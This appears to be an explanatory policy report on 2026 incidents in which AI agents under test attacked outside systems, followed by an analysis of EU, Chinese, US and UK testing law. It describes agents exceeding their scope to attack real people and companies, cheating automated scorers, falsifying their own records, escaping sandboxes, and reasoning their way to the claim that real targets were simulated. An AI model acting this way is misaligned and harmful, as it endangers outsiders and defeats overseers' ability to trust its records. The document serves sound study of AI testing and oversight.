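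The misconfigured task was an ordinary mistake: in a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In a closed test, this would only have wasted a run or spoiled a score, but here the agent had internet access and now had a reason to look for a solution outside the test environment. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

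Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, which was also normal. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Reading the records later is enough to find a faulty score, but it cannot stop an agent that is already writing to strangers.

Finally, the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people. Developers train their models to behave acceptably without such instructions, so it had not been clear that testers needed to state these limits.

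Open access was the most important of these choices. Without it, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone unless an agent had first broken out of the sandbox. Clearer instructions and a solvable task would only have made an attack less likely.

### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might simply have been confused. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They describe the work in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI report published on 23 October.

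Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run the investigators sampled, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction had much more effect than the evidence did. When the summary also included a section telling the model not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Clear limits are therefore worth stating, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for them to be the only protection.

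The model's arguments were also suspiciously one-sided. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. If the model had simply been confused, it should have made some mistakes in the other direction too. The pattern fits what the investigators call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to finish the task.

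Six of the seven models in the experiment, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would hurt real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

Anthropic had already changed its mind about a similar case. In July it had described attacks by its models during tests as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding context, and these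 copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Newer models did better. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason. One explanation is better training, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. The other is that newer models more often recognise when their behaviour is being tested. UK AISI's investigators think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model in their experiment, did not attack. Both may be partly right, but an improvement that depends on recognising a test would disappear in real use.

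UK AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident independently and was sharing its records with METR in October. As of 25 November, the institute's list of posts included none on the outcome of that review.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two weeks before the British incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents started out looking for a way to cheat and ended up attacking Hugging Face.

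OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unusually persistent internal model. Each was supposed to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete with the flaw they were supposed to exploit. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed that they could see one another's activity in a shared store of software packages. One of them turned the store into a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

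Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that proved success. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their records and reject any string obtained by the wrong method. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on the records check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their strings on the first day.

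The agents also found ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some falsified entries, though only on a small scale. The usual remedy for cheating is to read the records afterwards, and falsification makes that less reliable. The investigation covered so much material that the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it excluded from the inquiry both earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure.

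OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own test records. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. The scan missed a fourth, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a faulty configuration allowed it.

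Unlike in the British incident, these attacks reached their targets. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic later agreed to let METR investigate these incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

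On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

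Agents therefore reached outside systems when testers had opened internet access on purpose, when they had left it open by mistake, and when they had tried to block it. A rule against open internet access would have prevented the British incident, and a proper check of the configuration would have prevented Anthropic's four. Neither measure would have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

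### Realism and containment

Testers want conditions like those a real attacker would have, because an agent without the usual tools may fail at something it could otherwise do. But every connection that makes a hacking test more realistic also gives the agent a way to affect people outside the test.

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

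The institute's riskiest tests were still paused on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable hacking model to date.

In the meantime, the institute had used a safer tool, Petri, on Astra. Petri has other AI models simulate the whole exercise, so nothing the tested model does can reach a real person. However, a capable model may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

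A model's claim that its surroundings are fake is also unreliable. In July, Mythos 5 made that claim about real people. If testers dismissed every bad action accompanied by such a claim, they would have dismissed the July attack if they had first seen it in a simulation. The investigators therefore recommend treating bad actions as important evidence of a fault even when the model writes that nothing is real.

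Live monitoring allows somewhat more realism, because testers can stop a run that goes wrong. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic whenever they reduce its safeguards against hacking. It also asks them to keep internet access off by default, confirm that every task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which a model may find to be false.

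A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tried a new monitor of this type on the PyPI incident, the monitor also concluded that everything was simulated, because the model insisted it was. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. In the British case, the alert came from network traffic, which the agent's explanations could not affect.

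OpenAI chose stronger isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving training and testing into offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack the barriers. The weaknesses they found included ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between separate tasks. It is much better for a company to find such weaknesses itself, but they also show that even an offline test needs several layers of protection.

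### Why testing "before deployment" can come too late

The promises of 2023 and 2024 mostly rest on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. That made sense when the main worry was misuse by customers. But no malicious customer was behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and one of the models involved had never been released. A model may even be more dangerous inside a company than after release, because it may not have finished safety training, testers often switch off its filters, and hacking tests reward persistence over thousands of runs.

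Pre-release tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in long, realistic work. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar point about an earlier model. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before employees could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The think tank still considers testing before release necessary, but argues that the main protection should be gradual deployment, live monitoring, procedures for handling incidents, and repeated decisions about whether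 a model may stay in use.

UK AISI says the July incident involved the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover before more capable models spread. That is partly fair, since the institute was open about the incident and gave other testers a detailed warning. But it was comparing two cyber ranges, not testing whether models would respect limits, and it discovered the behaviour only after real people had become targets.

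The institute also pointed out that the models are not commercially available in the configuration it tested. This does not account for the organisations that already use Mythos 5 through Anthropic's partner programme. Anthropic acknowledges that their version "likewise runs without cyber safeguards", and in August it was still developing safety practices for these partners. The test was therefore closer to real use for Mythos 5 than for an ordinary public model.

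By October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was warning more broadly that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It proposes to work out better practices with developers, without trying to impose requirements. The Seoul commitments mentioned assessing risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". To cover the July incidents, a commitment would have to specify what a developer or tester checks before an agent's first run, who can stop that run, and how soon they must tell the people it affects.

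## Testing backed by law in the European Union, and proposals elsewhere

Government tests over the past three years depended on the developer's consent, except for tests of open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to these models and fine companies that break the rules.

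### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could seriously affect public health, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so that model was already above the threshold. The chairs of the code's safety chapter, who oversaw the drafting of the EU's guidance for developers in 2025, gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk.

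Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas the American threshold is classified. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so it cannot avoid the EU's rules by not making contact.

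The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The testing duties also cover open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out.

### What developers must test

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work. The developer must also assess and reduce risks that stem from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model against attackers. The article does not specify which tests to run, how much computing time to allow or which results are acceptable.

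A code of practice supplies some of that detail. Experts including Yoshua Bengio drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it meets the same duties in some other adequate way.

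A signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. For each one, it gathers general information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates the risk, and keeps monitoring the model after release. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories do this before release and again before major updates. They report to the Commission's AI Office but do not have to wait for its approval. Companies also set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now examine their reasoning and object.

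The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises two exceptions: the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe to another one, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the white-box access that outside testers had rarely received by early 2026.

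Both exceptions depend heavily on the company's own judgement. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface argues that outside assessment should be the default, and that a company should be exempt only if it finds no qualified assessor within four weeks. This stricter rule is also meant to bring new testing organisations into the market, since they are more likely to enter if they can count on demand.

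According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must report serious incidents after release by set deadlines, such as two days if critical infrastructure is affected. They must also keep records of their safety work for at least ten years. Reporting deadlines don't help when nobody notices an incident, as with one from January 2026 that Anthropic found in its own test records in August.

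### What the Commission can do

| Power | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| Test a model, directly or through appointed experts | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk | A test has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
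| Keep a model off the market as an interim measure | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement |
| Impose a fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

*Article 92* of the Act gives the European Commission the power to test models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". No private evaluator has a comparable right. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record its testers' activity. This would make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

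Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" that a developer withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request can be fined. The AI Office can negotiate with the developer first, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding without writing a new rule.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for a start-up with €50 million would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". A company can therefore be fined for hiding evidence of another violation, even if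 that violation is never proven.

The interim power is the closest equivalent to the American order that took Fable 5 offline in June. That order relied on a law written for exports. The Commission could act under the AI Act itself, but it would need initial evidence that the developer had broken the Act. A single jailbreak would probably not be enough, because testers find jailbreaks in every model. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess the danger or reduce it properly.

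### Staff, money and contractors

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office was adding 38 people. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff, while UK AISI has more than 100 technical researchers. The AI Office also has to handle copyright, transparency and complaints, while UK AISI has no law to enforce.

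The office relies on outsiders for much of its expertise. It is advised by a panel of 60 independent scientists, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser. For testing, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. By comparison, UK AISI receives £66 million a year, which also covers staff pay.

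The Commission may have difficulty appointing the best testers. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations know how to test frontier models, and most of those that do, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, have worked with the companies they would be evaluating. The rule does not bar them automatically, but applying it strictly would leave few candidates. The AI Office has published a workshop report on the problem, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and has since called for participants in another workshop, on embedded evaluators.

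With limited staff, the office must also choose which dangers to examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover threats to fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, cited the office's "lack of capacities" and hoped it would not spend its energy on niche concerns. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement.

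Other governments also find it easier to create institutions than to equip them for testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed confidential testing.

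### The first use of the powers

On 31 July, two days before its powers began, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used those powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the developers.

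*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report from October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such demands. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

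Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

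The companies' most obvious defence is that the Act does not cover research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) excludes research on them from the whole Act, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers argued in October that these exclusions put the summer's incidents outside the Act, because they happened during testing.

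People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it names development as a source of the risks that companies must assess. The exemption also fits an unreleased model much better than one on sale, and OpenAI's agents included copies of both. The company started the run on 8 July and released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. Assuming the release included Europe, that model was on the market there for most of the five days that followed the start of the run.

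The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception may not apply to the agents that attacked real companies, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended their tests to be isolated. The argument that the exemption does not apply is therefore reasonable but uncertain, and it is strongest for models that the companies were already selling. If the exemption does apply, the EU could punish a developer for poor testing before release but might be unable to act when the testing itself causes harm.

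### Rules in China and the United States

China comes closest to requiring official permission before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

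The standard's list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values" and includes discrimination and infringements of people's rights. It mainly concerns what a chatbot tells the public, not whether a model can break into a network. Kimi K3 went on sale even though its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered an accident like OpenAI's either.

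California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators or give the state a right to test the model.

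SB 53 is, however, clearer than the EU's Act on internal use. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The duty to report accidents is narrower. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified as a loss of control.

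At the federal level, the June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its testing section. The draft Great American AI Act would license auditors instead of models. A government licence would give auditors a reason to be strict, since they could lose it for careless work, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

Belfield's proposal would go further by letting regulators refuse to authorise a release until independent tests showed that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe. Regulators could also demand more tests or further training. In time, the largest training runs might also need approval in advance, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments do. Approval before training could address the risk of accidents during development, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

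### The British debate

On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended voluntary testing before Parliament but did not rule out legislation. As evidence, he said UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Two months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which weakened his argument.

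eWeek points out that a British law would have to define what testers may examine: only the model, or an agent with its tools, passwords and network access. A law limited to the model alone would miss much of the danger, because what an agent can do depends on what its operator connects it to.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. That order makes sense if the main obstacle is the US government,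 which had asked companies in September to withhold models from British testers. But it leaves UK AISI dependent on goodwill during the negotiations.

### What law adds and what it costs

A law covers companies that would rather not take part. Meta declined to sign the EU's code but is still bound by the Act, whereas in June the White House was still urging Meta to join the American reviews. The threat of legal force may also have helped the EU get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In the spring a Commission spokesman said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once its powers began in August, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After months of requests, Anthropic agreed in June, two months before those powers began. But it was also making its Mythos models more widely available at the time, so the EU might have got access anyway.

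Legal powers can also be risky to use against companies from a more powerful country. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. And if the White House again asked a company to hold back a model that the Commission had ordered it to hand over, the company would have to disobey one of them.

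Law is also slow. The EU's testing duties took effect a year after the Act did, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year after that. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Before it can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. Some of this delay protects companies from hasty mistakes. The US government restricted Fable 5 within days of its release, but it acted on disputed evidence and soon reversed the decision.

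Industry critics say the Act diverts money from engineers to lawyers, and Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late. A developer could also produce all the required documents from tests that are too short or too easy. Nobody can yet tell how common this is, because the Commission has published no decision on whether a frontier developer's tests were good enough. The best remedy is the Commission's power to run its own tests, provided it has staff who can do so.

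There is little evidence so far that the law has destroyed trust. Most developers signed the code, and the AI Office still calls informal dialogue on compliance its "first tool of choice". The planned investigations will be a harder test because they concern incidents the companies disclosed themselves. Anthropic found its first three only because it searched its old test records after OpenAI came forward. A company that expects a fine for what it finds has less reason to search that thoroughly. The Act can punish a developer for not reporting a serious incident it knows about, but proving that a developer should have looked for one is much harder.
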